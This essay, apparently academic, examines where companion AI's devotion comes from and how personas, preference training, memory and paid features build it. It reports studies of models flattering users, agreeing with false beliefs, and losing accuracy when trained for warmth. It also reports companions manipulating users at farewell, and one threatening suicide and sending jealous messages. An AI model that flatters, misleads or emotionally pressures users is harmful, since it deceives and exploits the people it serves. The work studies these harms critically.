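Hester takes Jibo as a sign that the smart home is automating emotional labor before housework. She uses "emotional labor" more broadly than Hochschild did, to include unpaid care within families. In Jibo's advertisement, women still knead dough, do Grandma's grocery run and cook Thanksgiving dinner, while the robot tells the stories. Hester sees the same pattern in television, which parents use to occupy children while they clean. As the mother of three small children, she doesn't look down on this, but she concludes that "we've inadvertently automated quality time".

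Her evidence is one advertisement for a failed product, read alongside histories of housework. It shows what a company expected families to want, but not how families with such robots spent their time. Another explanation for the order in which automation arrived, which doesn't depend on the history of servants, is that a machine that talks is easier to build than one that can find a sock under a bed.

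In *The Smart Wife*, Strengers and Kennedy (2020) trace digital assistants to the American housewife of the 1950s, whom they describe as white, middle class and nurturing. They use "smart wife" for any device that does work traditionally done by wives. Their argument draws on broader research than any of the others discussed here. According to Linda Paxling's review, they interviewed and observed Australian households, interviewed people in the Australian industry, and analyzed trade articles and promotional videos from several countries. This research is good evidence of how companies sell the devices and how people live with them, but weaker evidence of what designers at Amazon or Apple intended.

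The roles of servant and wife overlap in Strengers and Kennedy's examples. They class Hikari Azuma, a Japanese hologram character, as a wife, but the user to whom it sends helpful messages during the day is its "master", a title from domestic service. A wife, much more than a maid, was supposed to love the person she looked after, so marriage may explain the affection in companion apps better than service does.

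Atanasoski and Vora (2019), in *Surrogate Humanity*, go back further, to slavery and indentured labor. They argue that robots, AI and online platforms stand in for human workers whom a racist and patriarchal labor system had already devalued. Their reasoning starts from the household, where, as Technosphere Magazine's *Biopolitics of Trust in the Technosphere* explains, the male head could seem free and self-reliant only because a wife, children, servants and slaves did the work that kept him alive. Schnepf's *Disenchanting Technoliberalism* describes how Atanasoski and Vora extend this "surrogate human effect" to machines. On this view, the owner of a helpful robot enjoys the same sort of freedom, and again does not have to think about who makes it possible.

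The book interprets many cases, from sex robots to military drones. This range suits a theory of labor but makes the theory hard to test on machines' manners, since a drone and a companion app behave so differently. In a discussion reported in the University of Cambridge's *Surrogate Humanity*, one speaker asked how the book places machines in relation to enslaved people, and whether its account of race applies worldwide. The comparison with slavery is strained in at least one respect, because slaveholders had to suppress the will of the people they enslaved, while a machine such as a vacuum cleaner has no will to suppress.

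Muldoon and Parke apply these ideas to companion apps, arguing that companies give companions feminine traits of care and docility, and sometimes a racial identity without its history, because familiar stereotypes of service make the product more appealing. Microsoft gave Xiaoice, a chatbot it released in Asia in 2014, the persona of a young woman, as did the makers of Iruda, a South Korean chatbot from 2020. Muldoon and Parke connect such characters to a long Western tradition of portraying Asian people as efficient, obedient and machine-like.

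They rely mostly on theory, advertisements and other people's studies. The most direct finding they cite is that female personas behaved more submissively and male personas expressed more anger. This is harder to dismiss than an interpretation of an advertisement because it concerns how the models behave. But stereotypes about girlfriends, secretaries or nurses could produce it as easily as stereotypes about maids.

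A companion AI may not need to be feminine to be submissive. For the master's thesis *Me, My AI Boyfriend, and I*, Reilama (2024) conducted seventeen interviews with the companion characters themselves, across five services, and built longer relationships with two of them. Male, female and nonbinary companions were all submissive. Chatbots are unreliable interviewees, and one gave Reilama two different answers to the same question in a single session. If the pattern holds, though, something common to these products makes companions submissive whatever their gender, which could be a servant's role or just the aim of pleasing a customer.

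### Other possible sources

Customer service is the most obvious alternative to domestic service as the source of companion AI's devotion. A company that trains a chatbot to stay pleasant when a user insults it is asking for what Delta asked of its flight attendants. This explains the chatbot's patience and good temper, but not why it would claim to have been thinking about a user all evening, since flight attendants don't say this to passengers.

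The documented link between chatbots and psychotherapy is older than the one between chatbots and the English butler. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can turn a patient's statements into questions without knowing anything about the world. Some companion services still borrow from therapy. Reilama notes that Replika and Nomi offer therapeutic approaches to loneliness and heartbreak. Therapy's influence could explain why companions are so attentive and nonjudgmental.

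The longing and exclusive loyalty look more like romance than domestic service. Lovers in romance fiction think about one person all day, and language models learn from text that includes a great deal of fiction. Luka, the company behind Replika, also built Blush, an app modeled on dating apps such as Tinder, in which every match answers and makes the first move. In this respect the matches resemble suitors more than Victorian maids, who were supposed never to speak first.

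Designers have also borrowed from pets. Microsoft gave Windows users a cartoon dog called Rover in 1995 to help them search, and the robot Paro is modeled on a baby seal. An animal offers affection without judgment and seems delighted whenever its owner comes home. Science fiction is another source, and Kennedy and Strengers report in *Voice assistants* that the starship computer in *Star Trek* inspired Amazon's Alexa. But fictional machines can be domestic servants too. Jibo's advertisement featured Rosie, the robot housekeeper from the 1960s cartoon *The Jetsons*.

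The hardest rival explanation to rule out is that people simply want kindness. They like others to be glad to see them, and dislike rejection. A company that tried several manners for its AI and kept the one that users came back to would probably arrive at something like devotion, even without knowing about lady's companions. The same wish would explain why Victorian employers wanted cheerful, attached servants.

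### Telling inheritance from resemblance

Useful features are poor evidence that companion AI descends from domestic service, because different people can invent them independently. Anyone selling companionship, for example, would want it to be available at night. Arbitrary customs would be better evidence, such as a companion that uses a title for the user while the user calls it by its first name, or one that stays silent until the user speaks. Hikari Azuma, who calls the user "master", fits this pattern. Most companion apps don't, since they chat on familiar terms and some send messages unprompted. Users often choose the companion's name, as some households renamed their maids, but people also name their pets, so this is weak evidence of descent.

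Internal memos, instructions to writers and interviews with developers could settle part of the question by showing which human roles a company had in mind. Negroponte supplied this kind of evidence for digital assistants, but neither Hester nor Muldoon and Parke quote the designer of a companion app saying anything similar.

A model might also pick up a servant's manner from its training text without anybody intending it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to look for this. The researchers had three open-weight models play characters from a list of 275, including a jester, a tutor and a ghost, and compared the models' internal activity in each role with their activity when behaving as usual. The closest roles included generalist, interpreter, reviewer and teacher. The researchers also examined models that had been trained to predict text but not yet to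 act as assistants. These models already had much the same main dimension of internal activity, and pushing a model along it brought out helpful human types such as consultants and coaches.

The default assistant therefore seems to draw partly on professionals in its training text rather than on domestic servants. This is weak evidence against inheritance from servants, and it applies only to default assistants. In one of the three models, romantic traits were among those furthest from the default, so a companion that expresses love for its user may draw on quite different characters.

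Researchers could repeat the exercise with a companion persona and add a housemaid, a butler, a nanny, a therapist and a romantic hero to the list. A close match with the housemaid would show only that the two are similar. A stricter test would train two small models on the same text, but with novels, memoirs and manuals about servants removed for one of them, and then give both the same companion training. If both came out equally devoted, domestic service could not be a necessary source of that devotion. Nobody appears to have tried this. The servant's influence on the butler-like manner of some digital assistants is well documented, but its influence on the affection of companion apps remains a conjecture.

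### Who holds power in each arrangement

Even if a companion app had exactly the manner of a servant, the two would differ greatly in who holds power. The table compares a typical live-in servant of the kind Davidoff describes, a carer who visits or lives with a client today, and a commercial companion app.

| | Live-in servant | Paid carer | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | The employer, in wages, room and board | The client, the family, an insurer or the state | The user, through subscriptions and extras, though basic use is often free |
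| **Who gives the orders** | The employer and the employer's family | The client and family, often alongside an agency | The user, within rules that the company sets and can change |
| **Who profits** | The household gains the labor, and a placement agency may take a fee | The agency or care company, if there is one | The company |
| **Who can refuse or leave** | The servant can quit, but may lose her home and her reference | The carer can resign and may refuse some tasks, and the client can ask for someone else | The user can leave and the company can withdraw the product, but the character cannot quit and refuses only as the company's design allows |
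| **Who has needs** | Both, though employers expected servants to hide theirs | Both, and employment law often protects some of the carer's | The user has needs and the company wants revenue, but nobody has established that the character needs anything |

A Victorian mistress gave her maid orders and benefited from the work, but with a companion app, the user gives most of the orders and a company takes the profit. Muldoon and Parke cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and that advertising could raise this fivefold. The user is therefore the person most open to exploitation, because the company can take advantage of their attachment to the character, much as an employer could take advantage of a maid's loyalty.

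Companion AI companies may be copying what employers wished for in a servant and leaving out the limits that real servants set. In 1965, American employment agencies lobbied for visas for foreign live-in maids because they wanted women whose families would not get in the way. *Never Obsolete* quotes their complaint that day workers came late and left early because of their own "household chores and family cares". The government's Women's Bureau estimated that only a fifth of such workers had no direct family responsibilities.

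Companion AI companies advertise something similar. Reilama quotes Luka's promise that a Replika "will always be by your side" and another service's offer of a chatbot that satisfies the user's "needs and expectations". Dora Holtom corrected a mother who made the first promise on her nanny's behalf.

The thesis fits the marketing well but needs some qualification as an account of the products. Software doesn't get tired or have a sick child, so nobody had to decide to leave those limits out. But a company could design a companion that objects to insults, ends a conversation at midnight or declines to promise to stay forever. The thesis applies to limits like these, because a company that leaves them out has made a choice.

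Companies have also copied only part of the ideal. Employers wanted maids who worked in silence and went unnoticed, but a companion app that did either would be useless. The app's closest counterpart is the lady's companion. Some users don't want complete compliance, either. Muldoon and Parke cite a study of male Replika users on Reddit who enjoyed "training" an ideal girlfriend but also wanted some spontaneity and sass. They apparently wanted a companion with a will of its own, but only within limits they set.

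### Hidden human chat workers

Some of the affection that people buy online comes from workers they never see. In *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*, Michael Geoffrey Asia (2025) describes doing this work in Nairobi. He had trained for the air cargo business, found no job in it, and labeled data for AI systems before signing up as a "text chat operator" with New Media Services. The job was to hold romantic and sexual conversations under invented identities. He typically had three to five profiles, and might play a lesbian student in one window and a male trainer in another. Several workers could share a profile, so he often had to read back through a chat and continue where a stranger had left off.

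The company paid Asia five cents a message, set a minimum length, and tracked his speed and how well he kept users engaged. He could not refuse or skip a conversation. A nondisclosure agreement kept him from telling his wife about the work, and she slept a few meters away with their children while he told other people that he loved them. The platform sometimes checked that its workers were human. Once, Asia responded to a check by insisting that he was a real woman, then realized that he had defended the character instead of himself. His account resembles that of Miss Gwyn, who sang for her employer while mourning her sister, and it describes the strain that Hochschild feared.

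Its evidence about AI is less clear. Asia writes in his preface that much of his work involved impersonating and training AI companions, but later he presents both as suspicions. Some users asked whether he was real, the platform recorded every message, and he came to believe that his chats were training his replacement. He also wondered whether customers thought they were talking to an AI girlfriend they had bought when they were talking to him. The company never confirmed either suspicion. He thought it equally possible that the users came from ordinary dating sites, in which case they believed they were talking to the person in the profile.

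Asia also interviewed seven colleagues and names several other platforms that advertised such jobs, so the work is not limited to him or to one employer. But a sample of Asia and seven people he worked with can't show how common these conditions are, and the testimony doesn't link the chats to Replika, Character.AI or any other known companion product. Language models can now produce such messages for far less than five cents each, so companies have little reason to hide a person behind a companion app.

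If a company did train a companion on old transcripts of chats like Asia's, the model would have learned its devotion from people who were not allowed to say no. That devotion would then come from human service, though from paid intimate chat rather than the Victorian household. Companies could settle the question by disclosing where their training conversations came from, as Asia asks them to.

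## How devotion is built into a product

A companion's devotion comes from several parts of a product. The central part is a language model, which its developer trains first to predict text, using a very large collection of it, and then to converse in a particular manner. Ordinary software around the model stores facts about the user, sends notifications and charges for extras. A company can rewrite a character's instructions in an afternoon, but a habit the model picked up in training is harder to change or even notice.

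### The persona and its instructions

The persona is a written description of the character. The software places it before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, and it influences every reply. For the man who opened his app at half past one, it might read, "Mia is tender and patient. She has missed him all day, and she never takes offense." The model then writes what such a character would plausibly say, so nobody at the company has to write the line about thinking of him all evening.

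Users write many of the personas themselves. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) report on interviews and chat diaries from 16 young adults who had dated an AI, apparently the same group as in their study of AI romance. One woman chose a user-made Character.AI persona based on a character from a novel she didn't know. It seemed a gentleman at first, but later told her that she looked like an idiot and should change her dress before a party. In the novel, the character has a mental illness.

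A persona can also have effects that its writer didn't ask for. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 fairly small models with personas that varied in agreeableness. In nine of them, more agreeable personas were more sycophantic, and the correlation was very strong in some (0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B). The correlation was negative in three others, though weak in two of those. The remaining model agreed with the user every time, whatever its persona.

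Instructions to be warm can affect accuracy too, though unpredictably. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4o-mini to be increasingly warm, and its score on math word problems fell from 91.5% to 84.6%. An instruction to be warm only about emotional matters lowered the score by about one point. But when they gave Llama 3.1 8B a prompt that asked for warmth everywhere, its math score rose from 39% to 65% and its medical reasoning score halved. The math score may have risen because the long prompt helped the model reason in steps.

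### Training on human preferences

Developers also shape a model's manner by asking people which replies they like. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. From many such choices, a second model, the reward model, learns to give every reply a score that predicts what raters will choose. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

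Here rA and rB are the scores of the two replies, and the probability depends only on the gap between them. It is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

The developer then trains the chat model to write replies that score higher. Training for the score alone can produce strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly, so the developer instead maximizes the average score minus a penalty, which is a weight times the model's drift from its original version. Developers usually measure drift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the new probabilities of the possible replies with the old ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular shortcut that pursues the same result without a separate reward model.

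Suppose the man types only that he has had a bad day. Reply A is "Oh love, I'm so glad you're home, tell me everything." Reply B is "Sorry to hear that. Do you want to talk about it?" Raters choose A, the warmer reply, 60% of the time. The formula then gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.405. Suppose also that the original model was equally likely to write either reply.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a known solution to this maximization problem. For two replies, it comes to this:

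new odds of A = old odds of A × exp((rA − rB) / penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the multiplier is exp(ln(1.5) / 0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. Even odds become 58 to 1, so the model writes the warmer reply about 98% of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred the cooler one.

The penalty weight affects how often the trained model writes the warmer reply as much as the raters' preferences do. At a weight of 1, the model would write it 60% of the time, exactly matching the raters. At 0.2, it would do so 88% of the time. The result also depends on the original model. If that model wrote the warmer reply only 1% of the time, training with a weight of 0.1 would raise that to about 37%.

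This idealized example assumes that the replies differ only in warmth, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, and that training reaches the best possible solution. Real reward models learn from limited comparisons and make mistakes, and training stops well short of the optimum. Scores also reflect accuracy and clarity, which may favor the cooler reply. If a model already assigns high probability to the right answer, training has little probability left to shift.

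Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user above truth. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess, or had the user challenge a language model's answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more replies, which makes the optimization stronger, increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others.

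Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract points from replies that endorse a user's false belief. If reply A in the example had endorsed one, subtracting 0.405 would have brought the odds back to even. Endorsement is hard to recognize reliably, because a model can endorse a belief by what it leaves out. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, because people favor answers that match their own beliefs. If they are right, a companion app that learns from its users' own ratings would be especially prone to this bias.

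### How strongly raters favor agreement

The 60% in the example is close to the figure for agreement in some real data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user in three collections of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two chatbots' replies, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. The rest were ties, and without them the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time. The share was about the same in a collection that Anthropic built with paid raters, but only 52% in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries.

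Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right, which is not a flaw. The collections differed most when the user was wrong. When users made unfounded claims about morals or relationships, raters favored the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and the less agreeable one by 2 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who did this work at Meta, conclude that whether raters teach models to flatter depends on who rates, which messages they see and what the developer asks them to judge.

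Developers increasingly have another model rate replies against written criteria, which can also train a model to agree too readily. The same researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate" users' views, and those for social harmony favored replies that avoided corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on criteria for 20 such values, and other versions on criteria that rewarded the opposite of each. After 1,000 training steps, the first set agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests and the second in 36.9%.

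Three points is much smaller than the jump in the worked example. The researchers also chose the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects. Still, the gap grew throughout training, and it reached six points for supportiveness, the value closest to what a companion app sells.

Whatever its sources, the habit of affirming users is common. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026).

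### What training for warmth does to accuracy

A developer can also train for warmth directly, by giving the model examples of warm replies to imitate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this with five models, including GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer, with more empathy, informality and validation, while keeping the content the same. After training on these replies, the models answered questions with checkable answers.

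The warm models made more mistakes on every test. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, which is less than the "10 to 30" in the paper's abstract. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees with the claim.

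This combination matters for companion AI because people often turn to a companion when they are sad. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether any retraining would have done the same damage by training three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Error rates stayed about the same or fell. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, caused similar but smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy.

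Shi and colleagues dispute the explanation. They rebuilt the experiment with about ten times as many conversations and added a version that kept ChatGPT's replies in their original tone. Training on this version lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm one, and sometimes more. On questions about common misconceptions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74% to 65% correct after training on either version. They attribute the drop to the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual tests.

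However, the two controls aren't equivalent, because one used original ChatGPT replies and the other used newly rewritten cold ones. The contrast between warm and cold training in the first study still needs explaining. Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that warmth is partly to blame. When they trained models to be uniformly warm using a second dataset that resembled the tests, most scores barely changed. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, honesty fell in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. All three did better on that test when trained to use a warm tone only for emotional support.

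The lost accuracy therefore probably comes partly from retraining of any kind and partly from indiscriminate warmth. A general assistant can be warm about a bereavement and brisk about a tax form. A companion that is supposed to love its user has less room to switch, so the more reassuring results for selective warmth may not apply to it. The five models in the first study all date from 2024, and newer ones may handle the conflict between warmth and accuracy better.

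### Memory and messages the companion sends first

A language model doesn't by itself remember past conversations. The software saves facts about the user, or old messages, and adds some of them to the input before the model replies. This can affect users strongly. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her companion would suddenly bring up a small detail from days earlier, which made her feel that he genuinely cared. Another said she found her Replika more endearing as it learned more about her, until it "became more than a tool."

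Memory also makes models more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited misplaced agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the length of the text was not the cause. A likely reason is that the model can use a profile to predict what that user would like to hear. The users were invented, though, and the effect was weaker in a long conversation. Without any profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from almost zero to nearly 48%, so a developer can evidently avoid most of it.

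A model produces text only when software prompts it, so a companion writes first only because the company has set a timer or some other trigger. When one participant, a young woman, traveled to see her boyfriend, her companion sent notifications to her phone asking where she was and why she was with someone else. It added, "I could be better." Another participant suspected that the platform sent such messages partly to get her to chat. She also felt that her companion might be afraid of being ignored, since it experienced time only through talking with her.

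Companions keep conversations going more subtly by ending their replies with a question. One man told his companion that its words had made him feel better, and the conversation could naturally have ended there. Instead, the companion asked whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief" and told him it had all the time in the world for him.

### Paid features and the incentive to keep people talking

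*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising. All except Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, sold premium extras.

What a company gains from a user's devotion depends on how it makes money. Advertising rewards every additional minute of use. A cap on free messages also rewards longer use, because a user who reaches it in the middle of an emotional conversation has a reason to pay for more. Under a flat monthly subscription, long conversations only add to the company's computing costs, but an attached user is less likely to cancel.

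One of Chen and Hiniker's participants reached her message limit while quarreling with her AI boyfriend. He would angrily block her, and she had to win him back. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said, "and then you have to pay for more." The company earned money from these quarrels, though her account doesn't show that anyone designed them to sell messages.

Other users thought they got good value. A young autistic man said his companion, which described having the same family troubles as he did, helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. Another man had moved between apps looking for the one that produced the most explicit pictures.

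### What companions say when users try to leave

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and longer conversations were more likely to include one. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the software can still reply.

The researchers collected 200 replies to farewells from each of the six apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The rates of manipulative replies were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and 0% for Flourish. The average was 37.4% without Flourish and about 31% with it. The audit used short chats with a simulated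 stranger and no real users, so it doesn't show how the apps respond to someone who has used them for a year.

In a later experiment, 1,161 US adults talked with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows results from both the experiment and the audit. The audit percentages add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

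| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Jessie's reply | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | A polite goodbye | 0.2 | 16 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | "You're just going to leave?" | 1.5 | 55 |
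| Fear of missing out | 16% | "I want to say one more thing." | 3.6 | 98 |
| Restraint | 13% | "No, you're not going," while grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 |
| Ignoring the farewell | 3% | Not tested | – | – |

Every tactic kept people longer than the polite goodbye did, but not by making the conversation more enjoyable. Appeals to fear of missing out kept people by making them curious. The other tactics made people angry enough to answer back, or made them feel it would be rude to leave without replying. Of the 250 people whose later messages the researchers read closely, three quarters said again that they were leaving. One reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough," and another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol."

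Some of this effect is good manners. When a companion announces that it has one more thing to say, a person is almost obliged to ask what it is, and that question counts as engagement. Participants were paid, and they stayed for a minute or two with a character they had just met. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Neither experiment can show whether such farewells keep people using an app for months.

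They may even drive people away. In a final experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the exchanges and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the plea not to leave and 74 after the grabbed arm. After the line about one more thing it was 43, about the same as after the neutral goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues point out that curiosity is therefore especially attractive to a company, because it held people longest and they didn't seem to mind it.

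Ending a relationship can be harder than ending a chat. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants decided after an exam to delete her Replika, and its farewell made her second-guess everything. When she logged in years later, it told her it had missed her. The woman whose companion was the character from the novel tried to break up with it because it was possessive, and it threatened to kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat scared her enough that she doesn't want to try an AI relationship again.

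Companions didn't always cling to their users. When the same Replika's user said she would like to go out and talk to people, it told her that she should, and that until then she always had it. The interviews can't show how common either response is, because some participants had posted publicly about their companions and all of them chose which parts of their chats to share.

### Companions that ask for reassurance

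These pleas seem to contradict the norm of devotion, in which the one who serves has no competing needs. Several companions in the study voiced needs constantly. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she really did or was only there because he met some need of hers. A man wrote that he was tired of studying and asked his companion how she was. She replied that she now wondered whether he would stop talking to her when his life got better. He asked what made her worry, and the conversation turned from his tiredness to her insecurity.

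The contradiction mostly disappears given what the companions asked for. A nanny's needs, such as sleep or a free Sunday, take her away from her employer, but a companion's need for reassurance brings the user back, because the only way to meet it is to send more messages. That need is compatible with the user's wish for company at any hour, though it competes with studying, sleeping and seeing other people.

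The user can also enjoy being needed in this way. Someone who only receives care may feel like a patient or a customer, while being needed makes the relationship feel mutual. The same message can therefore please the user, make the character more believable and lengthen the session. A companion's loyalty is also flattering when it cares about nobody else, but that devotion turns into jealousy when the user mentions a boyfriend.

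Users may still come to feel responsible for the companion. Chen and Hiniker's participants said they felt obliged to look after theirs, and *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on people who put a chatbot's needs before their own. Chen and Hiniker call designs that exploit people's impulse to tend relationships "relationship-based deceptive patterns". The user still receives the service but now also does some of the emotional work, and the company benefits from both.

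### Deliberate design and side effects

Notifications, message caps and paid pictures have to be coded, so someone at the company decided to include them. Companies also say they want their products to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues quote OpenAI's aim of making its models "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic's of a "warm relationship" with users. Replika advertises itself as "The AI companion who cares". These statements explain why a company would want a companion to show affection, but they don't explain why it would want one to show jealousy.

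Sycophancy looks more like a side effect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite the company's explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term preference signals in training. Correcting an error within days is different from measuring it and leaving it in place because users come back.

Clinging farewells are harder to classify. A company might have instructed the model to produce them or rewarded it for longer sessions. The model might also be imitating needy lovers in fiction, or playing a possessive character that a user invented. De Freitas and colleagues infer a motive from how the apps make money, and the absence of manipulative replies from Flourish fits that. But Chai, which carried advertising, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the other five apps. Replika had no advertising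 and more than twice as many such replies as Chai. Chen and Hiniker write that companies design companions to hold on to their users, though their evidence came only from users.

The companies' instructions to their characters, their training criteria, and records of any tests comparing different goodbyes would help show whether the clinging is deliberate. A company that tested two goodbyes and kept the one that made users stay longer would have chosen the clinging deliberately, even if nobody there had written a needy line.

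## What users come to expect of other people

A user who receives devotion from a companion AI every day may begin to judge other people by that standard. Someone used to a reply within two seconds may start to mind when a friend takes a few hours to answer. Whether this happens, and whether it does harm, depends partly on how people form their standards for relationships.

### How a companion could raise the standard

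In 1959 the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley proposed that people judge each relationship against a personal standard, the comparison level. It is what someone has come to expect of relationships in general, largely from past experience. Rusbult (1980), in a paper on why people stay committed, restates their rule: satisfaction depends on the gap between a relationship's value to someone and that person's comparison level. In its simplest form:

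satisfaction = what the relationship gives − comparison level

Suppose a woman's past relationships have left her with a standard of 5 out of 10. She rates her closest friend at 6, one point above that standard, so the friendship satisfies her. She then starts talking every night to a companion that she rates at 9. If the companion makes up half of her standard and her earlier relationships the other half, the standard rises to 7. Her friend hasn't changed but is now one point below the standard, so the friendship disappoints her.

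The result depends on how much the companion counts toward her standard. If it counted for a tenth, the standard would rise only to 5.4, and the friend would still satisfy her. The friend would begin to disappoint her once the companion's share passed a quarter. Nobody has measured this share, and for some users it may be zero, just as a man can enjoy his dog's welcome at the door without expecting the same from his wife. The model predicts disappointment only if users put the companion in the same class as people.

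Lai and Cheon (2026), in *Fast-Food Intimacy*, describe an "ideal partner effect" among Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend on the social app Soul. The boyfriend's constant attention raised the women's standards for men offline and made dating seem less worthwhile. But the boyfriend also forgot things that a partner ought to remember, and some women responded by expecting less of it or by treating it as a useful support rather than a real connection.

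Thibaut and Kelley also described another standard, the comparison level for alternatives, which is roughly the best a person thinks they could get elsewhere. It determines whether people stay in a relationship rather than whether they enjoy it. A companion could raise this standard without changing the other. A woman might be satisfied with her husband's conversation and still take her worries to an app because it is easier.

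Standards could rise even among people who have never used a companion, though this is still conjecture. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, suggests that these products could change how available people expect others to be, much as email changed how soon coworkers expect an answer. Similarly, in Cowan's account of housework, families with washing machines came to expect cleaner clothes.

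### What users say has changed

In their interviews, Chen and Hiniker also asked the 16 young adults how dating an AI had affected them.

Several users said they had learned to communicate better. One woman used to hide her anger at a boyfriend until she exploded, but learned from her chatbot to say right away that she was upset. Another called her Replika "a trial run" for human relationships. It kept telling her she was funnier and cleverer than she thought, and she says these pep talks helped her approach the people who became her friends at college.

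Some also wanted better treatment than they had received before. The woman who learned to speak up had an ex-boyfriend who "would not listen at all". Her chatbot seemed to listen, and she decided to look for a man who would. The woman whose possessive companion came from the novel said she would now watch for possessiveness in men. Chen and Hiniker conclude that these relationships gave participants the confidence to wait for someone who would treat them well.

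Other users had come to see people in a worse light. A man who dated Grok called it "the perfect model" and human beings "imperfect prototypes", and said he now noticed people's bad qualities immediately. A woman who had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend said he was "probably the biggest victim of that", but she didn't think it was a big problem.

One woman said her companion had taught her to pause and name her feelings, and that she was calmer when other people lashed out. But she now found it hard to comfort anyone, which she attributed to having her own feelings validated all the time. The comparison level doesn't cover this difficulty, because it concerns what a person expects to receive from others. A companion with few needs gives its user little practice at comforting someone else.

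Another participant doesn't fit the model. She had never dated before, and nobody she knew came close to her AI companion. The model predicts that a human husband would disappoint her, so she should have become choosier. Instead she said she could probably accept whatever marriage her family arranged, even one without love, as long as it didn't hurt her or damage her interests. Her standard for a husband fell because the companion had already given her an ideal relationship and she no longer needed one from marriage.

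*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of intimacy with conversational AI, reports a similar division of labor by one participant, who described an AI as a soulmate and a husband as "the daily necessity". Comparing an AI with a human partner clarified how some participants felt about the partner, but it made others less tolerant of ordinary friction.

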